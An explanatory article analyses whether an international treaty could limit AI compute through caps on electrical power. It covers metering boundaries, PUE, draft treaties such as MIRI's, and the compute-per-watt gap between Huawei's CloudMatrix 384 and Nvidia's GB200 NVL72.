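# Electrical power as a treaty limit on AI compute when rival states' chips differ in energy efficiency

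## Why electrical power is considered as a limit on AI computing

A power cap on artificial intelligence would be a treaty limit, in megawatts, on the electricity that a single data center or all of a state's AI data centers together may use. The idea is part of a wider discussion of how the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, could restrain the most dangerous work and check that the other side was doing the same. Such a treaty could limit chips, the calculations they perform, or electricity. Electricity is a candidate mainly because a large data center needs substations and cooling plant and gives off a great deal of waste heat, all of which another state has some chance of seeing. No treaty of this kind exists, and the most detailed drafts limit calculations and chips rather than megawatts.

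### Operations, watts and heat

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include the B200 and the older H100 from the American company Nvidia, and the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei. Engineers measure a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Compute, which a treaty would be meant to limit, is the combined speed of a set of accelerators.

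*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, the rated speed of one H100 chip. A mixed collection of chips is counted as the number of H100s that would have the same total rated speed. Comparisons are valid only if both sides use the same number format, because many chips run faster with shorter numbers.

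Electricity is also measured as both a rate and an amount. A watt is a rate of one joule of energy per second, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A megawatt-hour is the amount of energy a one-megawatt load uses in an hour.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Each time a transistor switches, a small charge flows through silicon and metal, and their resistance warms them. The chip does no mechanical work, stores almost no energy, and sends out a negligible amount in its signals. A 700-watt chip therefore warms its surroundings like a 700-watt electric heater, and the operator has to remove that heat for as long as the chip is running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of treaty verification, puts both the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and the heat it must remove at about 10 MW.

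### From megawatts to compute

One identity connects the electricity of a site with the computing it delivers:

**delivered compute = (facility power ÷ PUE) × performance per watt of the IT load × utilization**

Facility power is all the power a site uses, including cooling and conversion losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by the IT load, which is the power that reaches the servers, storage and network equipment. Performance per watt is the rated compute for each watt of IT load. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that real work achieves. It is always less than one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

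A site that uses 13 MW and has a PUE of 1.3 supplies 10 MW to its IT equipment. If that equipment is rated at one trillion FLOP/s per watt, the site has a rated capacity of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, it delivers 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. In 100 hours, it would use 1,300 MWh and perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The amount of computing per watt depends on where power is measured. An H100 alone draws 700 watts, which gives 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data center with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW. That is 1,200 watts per chip, which gives only 0.8 trillion FLOP/s per watt. The other 500 watts go to the data center's other processors, network switches, fans and cooling. A treaty that set a limit in megawatts without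 specifying where to measure power would leave room for dispute over a gap this large.

### What the treaty drafts limit

The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft prohibits using more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a training run, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. The 100-hour run in the example above would break this rule. The draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for new runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

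A limit on total operations is hard to enforce alone, so the draft also requires any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so an illegal run on unmonitored hardware would be very slow. The threshold depends on the chips' computing capacity, regardless of how much electricity they use. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists both Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as examples of clusters above the threshold.

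Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, contain numerical thresholds, but none of these is in watts. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the numbers open.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (total training) | Prohibited above (speed) | Licensed or monitored above (speed) |
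|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s |

Five of the eight proposals use power as evidence, including power monitoring among the ways to find computing capacity that a state has not declared. The MIRI draft notes that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images. When the authorities find a site with unexplained consumption, they send inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest that this might mean visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure that none has become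 a data center. The authorities use power consumption only to decide where to send inspectors, who then examine the chips to settle the legal question of how much compute is inside.

The same paper rates power monitoring as very useful for checking on a foreign state when clusters hold 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and gives it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. It rates power monitoring lower for a government searching its own territory, presumably because that government can also use sales records and its own inspectors.

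Power measurements can also help check what chips are doing at known sites. The treaty text on the book's website allows measurements of power, heat and network traffic for this purpose, along with cameras, resident inspectors and the re-running of declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a check might work. The operator declares what its chips have done, and the inspecting side repeats a sample of that work on machines it trusts. Power meters and other sensors then provide an estimate of the data center's total computing. If the declared work falls well short of that estimate, the chips were also running something undeclared. Making the estimate requires a model of the cluster, including which chips it contains, to convert power readings into a number of operations.

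Baker and colleagues also come closer than the other drafts to proposing a power limit, but do not adopt one. Their method accounts for compute. They mention that one could account for electrical power instead, but object that power has broader uses than AI compute does. The objection is fair, because a megawatt can run a steelworks or a bank's servers as easily as a training cluster, whereas an accelerator has few uses besides AI.

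Scher and Thiergart are even more skeptical. They would track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding data centers, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant sites. In their example, 100,000 H100s are split among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site needs about 6 MW, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data center. They also point out that more than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search based on power use would mostly find data centers doing other work.

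### The case for megawatts

The most detailed draft treaties do not use a power limit. The case for considering one rests on the claims that power is physical, that outsiders can see it, and that it reveals little about what the chips are doing.

Power is a physical quantity, so a limit on it needs less definition than the alternatives. A training run's total FLOP exists only in the operator's logs or in somebody's reconstruction of them, and a treaty must also specify how to count it. The MIRI draft uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. AI chips are also hard to distinguish from other chips, and Scher and Thiergart note that the United States had to revise the criteria in its own export controls. A watt is the same everywhere. It is also the same for a smuggled chip as for a registered one, which may be the best argument for limiting power.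 Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the company that owns them, which leaves 4.5 million without a named owner. A chip register would start with those gaps, whereas a meter on a building covers every chip inside it, provided that inspectors know the building is there and no other supply bypasses the meter. The treaty would still have to define which buildings count as AI data centers.

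The claim about visibility has decent support for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones, though they acknowledge that this rests on a single study with a small sample. Their finding is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's doubts, which concern 6 MW, below that threshold. An observer can find a hidden data center by noticing that a building uses far more electricity than its stated purpose explains. But enforcing a cap requires a figure for the site's power use that is reliable enough to support an accusation against a rival government, and the evidence that reveals a site may be too vague to provide one.

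Power is also considered as a limit because governments and companies guard their models, data and methods, and a treaty that exposed them would have little support in either state. Scher and colleagues describe electricity data as generally less sensitive than other sources of intelligence and therefore easier to share. Baker and colleagues examined whether high-level measurements such as power draw could distinguish the development of AI models from their deployment, and found the information too coarse to complete any of the tasks that verification requires. This coarseness is a weakness for verification, but it makes power metering tolerable to a state that wants to keep its work private.

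However, how much a power meter reveals depends on how finely it measures. A monthly total for a whole site reveals almost nothing about the work done there. A sensor on each chip, which Baker and colleagues contemplate where inspectors want small margins of error, is meant to show what the chip has been doing. A power treaty could keep its advantage in secrecy only with coarse readings. Inspectors cannot tell from such readings whether the electricity was used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions, so the cap would have to restrict both.

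### Equal megawatts, unequal compute

Suppose all three claims hold, and two states sign a treaty that allows each of them 1,000 MW of IT load for AI. Both use exactly that much. State A's chips deliver one trillion FLOP/s per watt, and State B's deliver half of that. Although the meters in both countries show the same power use, A has a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, or about a million H100-equivalents, while B has about 500,000.

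B could ask for 2,000 MW to make up the difference. A would then want proof that B's chips are that inefficient, which the meters cannot provide. The efficiency ratio would also change. If B replaced its chips with ones as efficient as A's, its compute would double at the same power use, and under the larger allowance it would have twice as much compute as A.

China is in B's position where its data centers run on domestic hardware rather than bought or smuggled Nvidia chips, because Huawei's Ascend-based systems deliver less compute per watt than Nvidia's. To interpret a Chinese power reading, an American negotiator would need to know which chips were drawing the power.

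## What is counted: capacity, draw or energy, and where the meter sits

In the example of two states with 1,000 MW each, both ran their data centers at full power all year, and the meters recorded only the IT load. A treaty would have to settle both points. A limit of 100 MW could apply to the power a site is equipped to use or to the power it is using at a given moment. A treaty could instead limit the energy used over a year, in megawatt-hours. The quantity limited and the location of the meter both affect what a state can do under the treaty.

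### Capacity, draw and energy

An AI data center equipped to use 100 MW can serve as an example, with the same figures as the earlier ones: a PUE of 1.3, chips rated at one trillion FLOP/s per watt of IT load, and 40% utilization. It averages only 70 MW over a year because chips sit idle between jobs and technicians take machines out of service. That is normal, as Epoch AI, which keeps a database of 99 large AI sites, puts their average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. Over the year's 8,760 hours, the site uses 613,200 MWh.

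The table shows what the operator could do if the treaty turned each of these numbers into the limit.

| Limit | Highest rated speed in use | Most work in a year | Idle chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 100 MW | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 9.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | none beyond 100 MW |
| Draw of 100 MW | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 9.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | any number |
| Energy of 613,200 MWh a year | unlimited | 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | any number |

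A capacity limit restricts what the operator may build. The site could run at full power all year and use 43% more energy than it does now, but it could not keep any equipment in reserve.

A draw limit restricts how much equipment runs at the same time. Under a 100 MW limit, an operator could install 200 MW of equipment and run half of it. While the state complies, the spare equipment gives it only slightly more compute, by running all the chips at lower clock speeds to get more from each watt. But if the state leaves the treaty, it can run all of the equipment at full power the same day, whereas a state under a capacity limit would first have to buy and install the other half.

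An energy limit restricts the total work but not how fast it is done. The operator could build a 400 MW site, run it at full power for 64 days, and shut it down for the remaining ten months. The site would perform the same 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations as before, at several times the speed, and the operator could have a finished model by early March without breaking the limit. A shorter accounting period removes most of this problem. With a monthly allowance of 51,100 MWh, the 400 MW site could run at full power for only about five days a month.

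One advantage of an energy limit is that energy corresponds to total operations, as power does to operations per second, and the MIRI draft limits training runs by total operations. But a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the most that draft allows, takes only about 900 MWh at this site, or nine hours at full power. The annual allowance would cover about 680 such runs, so an energy limit could not enforce the draft's limit on each run at any site of this size.

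"Instantaneous" draw also needs a definition, because every meter averages over some interval. The international standard for data center efficiency, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), allows power meters at older sites if they log automatically at least every five minutes. A treaty could probably use a longer interval, because a few minutes above the limit would add almost nothing to a training run that lasts weeks.

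The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which requires larger data centers to report their energy use, defines capacity in two ways. "Installed information technology power demand" is the sum of the nominal power of the equipment in the computer rooms. "Rated information technology load" is the largest equipment load that the building's power and cooling systems can support at the desired level of availability. In a half-empty hall, the rated load is twice the installed demand. Operators must report the installed demand or, if they cannot determine it, the rated load, and must state which one they used.

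A treaty limit on installed demand would require a list of the equipment, which is nearly a chip inventory. Inspectors could estimate rated load from the building's transformers and cooling plant. However, the wording about availability in the definition of rated load creates a weakness, because many data centers have duplicate power equipment in case one set fails. A government in a hurry could give up that backup and use the duplicate equipment to power more chips, as far as the cooling allowed. The treaty would therefore have to count the spare equipment or prohibit operators from loading it.

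Negotiators could also weaken a limit by mixing capacity with average draw. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data have a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, and if they ran at 60–80% of it, their average draw would be roughly 12 to 16 GW. A treaty that set each state's limit at its present capacity but checked compliance by average draw would let the state run 25% to 67% more computing than when it signed.

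Of the three, capacity seems the best main limit for a treaty designed to guard against sudden withdrawal, because only it restricts the equipment a state has ready. Meters for draw and energy would still help check the declared capacity.

### Accelerators, IT load or the whole facility

The meter could cover the accelerators alone, all the IT equipment, or the whole site. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its data center database, contains factors for converting between them. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system of 72 accelerators, each watt of rated chip power comes with another 0.74 watts for ordinary processors, networking and other IT equipment. Cooling and electrical losses then add 20% at sites of the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere, on Epoch AI's default assumptions. The same 100 MW limit therefore means very different things:

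| 100 MW limit on | Power for accelerators | IT load | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 100 MW | 174 MW | 209–244 MW |
| IT load | 57 MW | 100 MW | 120–140 MW |
| Whole facility | 41–48 MW | 71–83 MW | 100 MW |

A limit on accelerators alone would be closest to the computing the treaty targets, but it would also be the hardest to check. ISO/IEC defines three places to measure IT energy, and the one closest to the chips is the server's input. Metering the chips separately would therefore require sensors inside the machines, which could expose secrets.

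Inspectors could instead calculate chip power from an outside reading, but the conversion factors are too uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes a different dataset, uses 1.82 where the newer notes use 1.74. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1,200 watts for each 700-watt H100 implies a factor of only 1.7 for the whole facility, including cooling. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in hardware, which an outside inspector would not know about. The realistic choice is between metering the IT load and metering the whole facility.

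### Power usage effectiveness

PUE is the ratio between the measurements at those two boundaries. ISO/IEC defines it in terms of energy instead of power, as the kilowatt-hours a data center consumes in a continuous 12-month period divided by those its IT equipment consumes in the same period. The ratio is always greater than one, and it averages over seasons and over busy and quiet hours. A ratio measured over any other period is called interim PUE, and one projected from a design is called designed PUE.

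A limit in megawatts needs a different ratio, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE and defines as the facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than annual PUE because the cooling plant must handle the hottest days.

Published annual PUE values vary widely. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025 and an Uptime Institute average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW and over. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.52 among 644 respondents, and 1.45 for the largest site that each respondent's company runs. New data centers with a suitable design and climate routinely reach 1.3 or lower. The survey averages give a small old server room the same weight as a giant new campus. Weighting sites by capacity lowers the average to 1.36, according to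 Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). A treaty that counts megawatts should use the weighted figure.

Suppose two operators with identical chips each have a site that averages 100 MW over the year. The first, with a PUE of 1.09, has about 92 MW for IT equipment, and the second, with a PUE of 1.44, has about 69 MW. The first operator gets 32% more computing from the same allowance, solely because less of its power goes to cooling and electrical losses.

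That comparison suits an annual energy limit. For a limit on capacity or draw, the relevant ratio is the peak one. Epoch AI's default peak ratios of 1.2 and 1.4 leave 83 MW and 71 MW, a difference of only 17%. These defaults are assumptions for sites without better data, so the 17% is rough. It still suggests that good cooling helps less under a megawatt cap than the usual PUE numbers imply, since even an efficient site must reserve power for the day when its cooling needs the most.

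Climate explains part of the variation. A data center in a cool place can cool with outside air for much of the year, while one in a hot place runs mechanical chillers. Donnellan and colleagues expect the spread of data centers into subtropical and desert regions to slow the improvement in average PUE. The European regulation requires operators to report "cooling degree days", which combine how far and for how long outdoor temperatures exceed 21°C. A facility cap would give operators a reason to build in cooler regions, and a state with few such regions would get less computing from its allowance.

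Cooling design also affects how much of a facility's power is left for chips. Evaporative systems remove heat by turning water into vapor, and Epoch AI assumes they need less power at peak than air cooling does. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of the top twenty data center operators, notes that using water on site can often lower PUE. An operator under a facility cap could therefore use more water to free megawatts for chips. Donnellan and colleagues expect further savings over the longer term from liquid cooling that carries heat directly from the chips and works at higher temperatures.

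### Equipment that can move across the boundary

A limit on IT load would remove the effect of climate and cooling, but only if the parties agreed on what counts as IT load. ISO/IEC counts everything inside the server racks as IT equipment, including fans and pumps, and treats cooling equipment elsewhere in the building as facility overhead. Operators can therefore change their reported IT load by moving cooling equipment into or out of the racks.

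A hypothetical 100 MW site has 80 MW of IT load, including 8 MW for server fans, giving it a PUE of 1.25. The operator replaces the fans with liquid cooling, whose pumps use 2 MW in a separate room. (The fan and pump figures are invented.) IT load falls to 72 MW and overhead rises to 22 MW. The site now does the same computing with 94 MW, but its PUE has worsened to 1.31. The operator could then add about 11% more chips under an 80 MW limit on IT load, or about 6% under a 100 MW facility limit. If the pumps were inside the racks, their 2 MW would count as IT load.

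Power conversion raises a similar problem. Electricity passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which bridges short outages with batteries, and then through distribution equipment to the racks, with some energy lost at each stage. ISO/IEC's basic category measures IT energy at the output of the UPS, so it counts every later loss as IT energy. The intermediate category measures at the output of the distribution equipment, and the advanced category measures at the servers' inputs, which excludes those losses. If 3% of the energy is lost between the UPS and the servers, the same site can report a PUE of 1.30 under the basic category or 1.34 under the advanced one.

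The European rules show how easily this definition changes. The 2024 regulation uses the basic category but lets data centers without a UPS measure elsewhere, including at a point they specify themselves, an option that a treaty between rivals could hardly copy. In September 2026 the Commission proposed amendments that would move the measurement closer to the equipment (National Law Review, *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings*, 2026). This would make PUE values worse, because a meter placed after the losses records less IT energy, which raises the ratio. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the July draft, instead expects the change to improve PUE values.

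The optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back count as IT equipment, although they do no computing. Both an IT cap and a facility cap therefore include their power, so a system that needs many of them to link its chips will get less computing under either cap. Only a limit covering just the accelerators would exclude them.

Batteries matter mainly for a limit on draw. A site with a 100 MW limit at its grid connection could discharge an 80 MWh battery to run at 120 MW for four hours, then recharge when its load was low. This would let the operator use spare grid capacity from periods of low load, but the site's average power could not exceed 100 MW. A meter at the output of the UPS would record the extra load, because it sits between the battery and the servers. It would not record power that the servers draw from batteries inside the racks.

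A treaty that relied on the site's electricity meter would also miss any electricity used to cool the site from outside. An operator can buy chilled water from a nearby supplier, whose chillers run on the supplier's own electricity. ISO/IEC accounts for this by requiring operators to measure the heat that the water carries away and multiply it by the supplier's electricity use per unit of cooling. That factor is 0.2 in its worked example, and operators must use 0.4 when the supplier's figure is unknown. For the site with 77 MW of IT load, this comes to 15 MW of electricity at the lower factor and 31 MW at the higher one.

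Exporting waste heat also affects the total. Some data centers use heat pumps to warm their waste heat enough for a city's heating network. ISO/IEC counts the electricity for those pumps as part of the facility's consumption, while the July draft of the European rules lets operators deduct it, according to Linklaters. None of these differences is large compared with the efficiency gap between Chinese and American chips, but because of any one of them, two governments could read the same meter and disagree about compliance.

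### Sites that mix AI with other computing

Both boundaries include computers that have nothing to do with AI, and neither the ISO/IEC standard nor the European regulation separates them from accelerators. Operators do report server capacity under the regulation, but as a general performance score that they can look up by the part numbers of the servers' ordinary processors. An inspector would learn little from that score about a hall full of accelerators.

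Suppose a 100 MW campus uses 60 MW for AI and 40 MW for ordinary cloud services. If the treaty counts the whole campus, the cloud services use up part of the state's AI allowance. If the treaty exempts the 40 MW, the state could fill the exempt halls with accelerators. Separate meters would show how much power each hall used, but inspectors would still have to go inside to check what equipment was using it. They would also need a rule for dividing the power of shared cooling plant. ISO/IEC addresses the same problem for data centers in office buildings, and concludes that an operator cannot calculate a proper PUE unless the shared systems are metered separately.

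In a colocation data center, customers install their own servers in rented space, and the landlord may not know what they run. The European regulation lets the landlord gather data from customers, through an anonymous scheme if necessary. It also requires each data center on a campus to be reported separately, but a group of buildings can count as a single data center. A treaty that limits each facility would need a firmer definition of a facility, because an operator could otherwise divide one large site into several smaller ones on paper.

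The European rules are useful drafting models, but their purpose is efficiency, and they leave gaps that would be unacceptable in a security treaty. They apply from 500 kW of installed IT power, which is about 500 H100-equivalents at the efficiency assumed here, or about thirty times the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. The Commission and the member states keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The proposed rating scheme would publish grades for PUE, from A at 1.15 or less to G above 1.9, but Linklaters reports that it will exempt data centers supporting defense and civil protection, which are presumably the ones a rival government would most want to know about.

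### Choosing between the facility and the IT load

The facility boundary is simpler to police. ISO/IEC names the utility meter as the typical place to measure total consumption, and inspectors could read it without entering the computer rooms. Outsiders could also compare the declared figure with the site's substations and cooling plant. The utility meter does not record purchased cooling or power generated on site, so inspectors would have to account for those separately.

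The IT boundary is closer to compute and removes most of the 17% or 32% advantage of an efficient building. It requires meters at every UPS or rack, and access to confirm that nobody has wired around them. The meters are accurate enough, because ISO/IEC requires accuracy class 2 or better, which means an error of about 2%, or 2 MW on a 100 MW site. Operators in China may already collect the figures, since the National Law Review article reports that China has minimum performance standards for new data centers.

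Limiting the IT load but estimating it from the utility meter and the operator's declared PUE would reward operators for overstating their PUE. An operator with a PUE of 1.09 could claim 1.44, and an inspector who read 100 MW at the utility meter would then calculate 69 MW of IT load instead of the true 92 MW. The hidden 22 MW would run roughly 22,000 H100-equivalents. Assigning every site the same standard PUE would remove the incentive to lie, but it would again favor sites with efficient cooling. It would also ignore ISO/IEC's warning that differences in weather, equipment and utilization make PUE unsuitable for comparing data centers.

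The facility boundary looks like the better choice for a treaty between states that do not trust each other. Its main drawback is that operators can gain compute by improving their cooling, but that gain is limited. PUE cannot fall below one, so a site at 1.44 could increase its IT load by at most 44% on the same annual energy, and a site at 1.09 by at most 9%. PUE does not measure chip efficiency, which has far more room for improvement.

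## How much computing a megawatt yields on Huawei and Nvidia systems

Better cooling can raise a site's computing by a few tens of percent at most, but different chips can more than double it. Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American hardware by comparing Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Most of their figures come from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

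### The two systems

Nvidia's system is a single rack of 72 accelerators connected by copper cables. Huawei's fills 16 racks. Twelve hold 32 Ascend 910C chips each, and the other four hold the switches that connect all 384 chips. The network uses 6,912 optical transceivers, each carrying up to 400 gigabits a second.

One Ascend 910C is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's accelerators, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many, so it is faster. The speeds in the table are for dense BF16. BF16 is a 16-bit number format common in training, and "dense" means the rating leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. One PFLOP/s is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The power figures are widely quoted estimates for the complete systems, excluding the building's cooling.

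| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Rated speed, dense BF16 | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s |
| System power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per accelerator, with its share of the system | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW |
| Speed per kilowatt | 0.54 PFLOP/s | 1.24 PFLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents per MW of IT load | 543 | 1,255 |

Per watt, Nvidia's rack is therefore rated at 2.3 times the compute of Huawei's system. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the largest the MIRI draft allows, would need about 560 MWh of IT energy on GB200 racks and 1,300 MWh on CloudMatrix systems, if both achieved 40% utilization. Huawei's system is also less efficient than Nvidia's older H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need 6 MW including cooling, or 833 H100s per MW.

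### Why the published ratios run from 2.3 to 2.6

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the ratio as 2.3 and credits SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis's own page has 2.5 in the text and 2.6 in the subtitle. All three figures come from one firm's analysis, so their rough agreement does not confirm any of them.

The explanation is probably the power estimate. According to Patel and colleagues, the CloudMatrix 384 uses 4.1 times the power of the GB200 rack, whereas 559 kW divided by 145 kW is only 3.9. Huawei's system has 1.67 times the rated speed, and dividing each power ratio by 1.67 gives 2.5 and 2.3. The comparisons for memory differ in the same way:

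| Extra power Huawei needs for the same amount of | Tom's Hardware | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Memory capacity | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

Every figure in the right-hand column is 5–9% higher, about as expected if SemiAnalysis had raised its power ratio from 3.9 to 4.1 without changing the chip specifications. If Huawei's system uses 559 kW, a ratio of 4.1 implies that a GB200 rack uses about 136 kW instead of 145 kW. The 2.6 figure would require a rack that uses about 129 kW, and may be left over from another draft.

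Even a difference of 9 or 16 kW in the estimate for one rack would matter in a negotiation. To match 1,000 MW of GB200 racks, China would need 2,300 MW at a ratio of 2.3 and 2,600 MW at a ratio of 2.6. The extra 300 MW would power Huawei hardware equivalent to about 160,000 H100s.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from the manufacturing process. The energy a transistor needs to switch is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it and its wiring hold per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors with shorter wires have less capacitance, and newer processes can often run at a slightly lower voltage. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it by 10% saves 19% of the energy. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made the vast majority of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips on its 7-nanometer process, despite American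 sanctions. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, uses a newer TSMC process.

Chip design accounts for another part. In its report on Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI attributes the speed difference between newer Huawei and Nvidia chips to die area and transistor density, and also to the design of the matrix-multiplication circuits, the clock speed and the paths that carry data within the chip. A chip that uses less energy to fetch and move numbers has more left for arithmetic. The 910C draws 72% as much system power per accelerator as Nvidia's chip and delivers 31% as much compute, so it yields about 43% as much compute per watt.

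Slower chips also use more energy on communication, because a job needs more of them. It takes about 230 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match the 72 accelerators in a GB200 rack. Chips working on one model constantly exchange intermediate results, so spreading a job over three times as many chips means more data has to travel between them. Sending a number to another chip takes far more energy than moving it a short distance within the same chip.

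Huawei's 384 chips are spread across 16 racks, and much of the traffic between them has to travel as light because copper cables carry fast signals only a short distance. The system has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. The figure in the subtitle of the SemiAnalysis study is 14 per chip, which probably covers only the network that joins the 384 chips and not the links to other systems. If each transceiver uses roughly 5 to 10 watts, together they use 35 to 69 kW, or 6–12% of the system's power. Without them, Huawei's power use per unit of compute would fall from 2.3 times Nvidia's to between 2.0 and 2.2 times. The switches use power too, but optical links look like a secondary cause, and most of the gap must come from the chips.

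In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar design, a system of 256 H100s with optical links, but according to Patel and colleagues it never put the system into production because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They think Huawei accepted these drawbacks because China has plenty of electricity and too few good chips. Part of the efficiency gap therefore comes from a design choice that made sense without a power cap. Under a cap, Huawei would have a reason to run its chips at lower speeds and voltages, which would yield more compute per watt but require more chips for the same total compute. Huawei is short of chips, so it might not be able to lower speeds and voltages much.

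### Number formats and memory

Nvidia's 2.3-fold advantage per watt applies to 16-bit arithmetic. Developers increasingly train and run models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. In 8-bit floating point (FP8), the GB200 rack's speed doubles to about 360 PFLOP/s. The Ascend 910C does not support FP8, as Epoch AI notes, so it must run such work in 16-bit and gains no speed. Nvidia's advantage per watt is therefore about 4.6-fold for FP8 work.

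This overstates Huawei's disadvantage in running finished models, because the 910C can calculate with 8-bit integers, which are often good enough for that work, though harder to use for training. A treaty that converted megawatts into compute would have to pick a number format. A Chinese negotiator would be right to object that a ratio based on FP8 counts operations China's chips cannot perform, while an American negotiator could object that a 16-bit ratio leaves out half the speed of American chips.

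Some work depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, than on arithmetic. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, which leaves their arithmetic units idle much of the time. Huawei's disadvantage in power use is smaller here. The CloudMatrix 384 has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of the GB200 rack and needs 1.8 to 1.9 times the power for the same bandwidth. Training is mostly arithmetic, and so is reading a user's question, because the model can process all the question's tokens at once.

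The same two sets of machines can thus differ by a factor of less than two or more than four, depending on the work. For a treaty on training, the 16-bit figure of 2.3 to 2.6 is a reasonable starting point, though the FP8 figure suggests it may be too low.

### What the chips achieve in practice

For a treaty, the relevant advantage is the ratio of the two sides' rated computing per megawatt multiplied by the ratio of their utilization. If American developers achieved 40% utilization and Chinese developers 30%, a rated American advantage of 2.3 times would become 3.1 times.

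There is little published evidence on Huawei's utilization. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* describes a training run on an Ascend 910C cluster that achieved more than 30% of the rated speed and completed over 1,500 steps without interruption. That would be respectable if confirmed by someone outside the project. Failed training runs also waste electricity. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

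Huawei's evidence is stronger for running finished models. Clark (2025), in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 417*, describes a paper in which Huawei reported record throughput from DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix. The result suggests that Huawei can keep the chips busy on a model its engineers have tuned them for. But throughput is measured in tokens per second, so comparing it with Nvidia's per megawatt would also require knowing how much power each system drew during the same test, on the same model and with the same limit on how long users wait.

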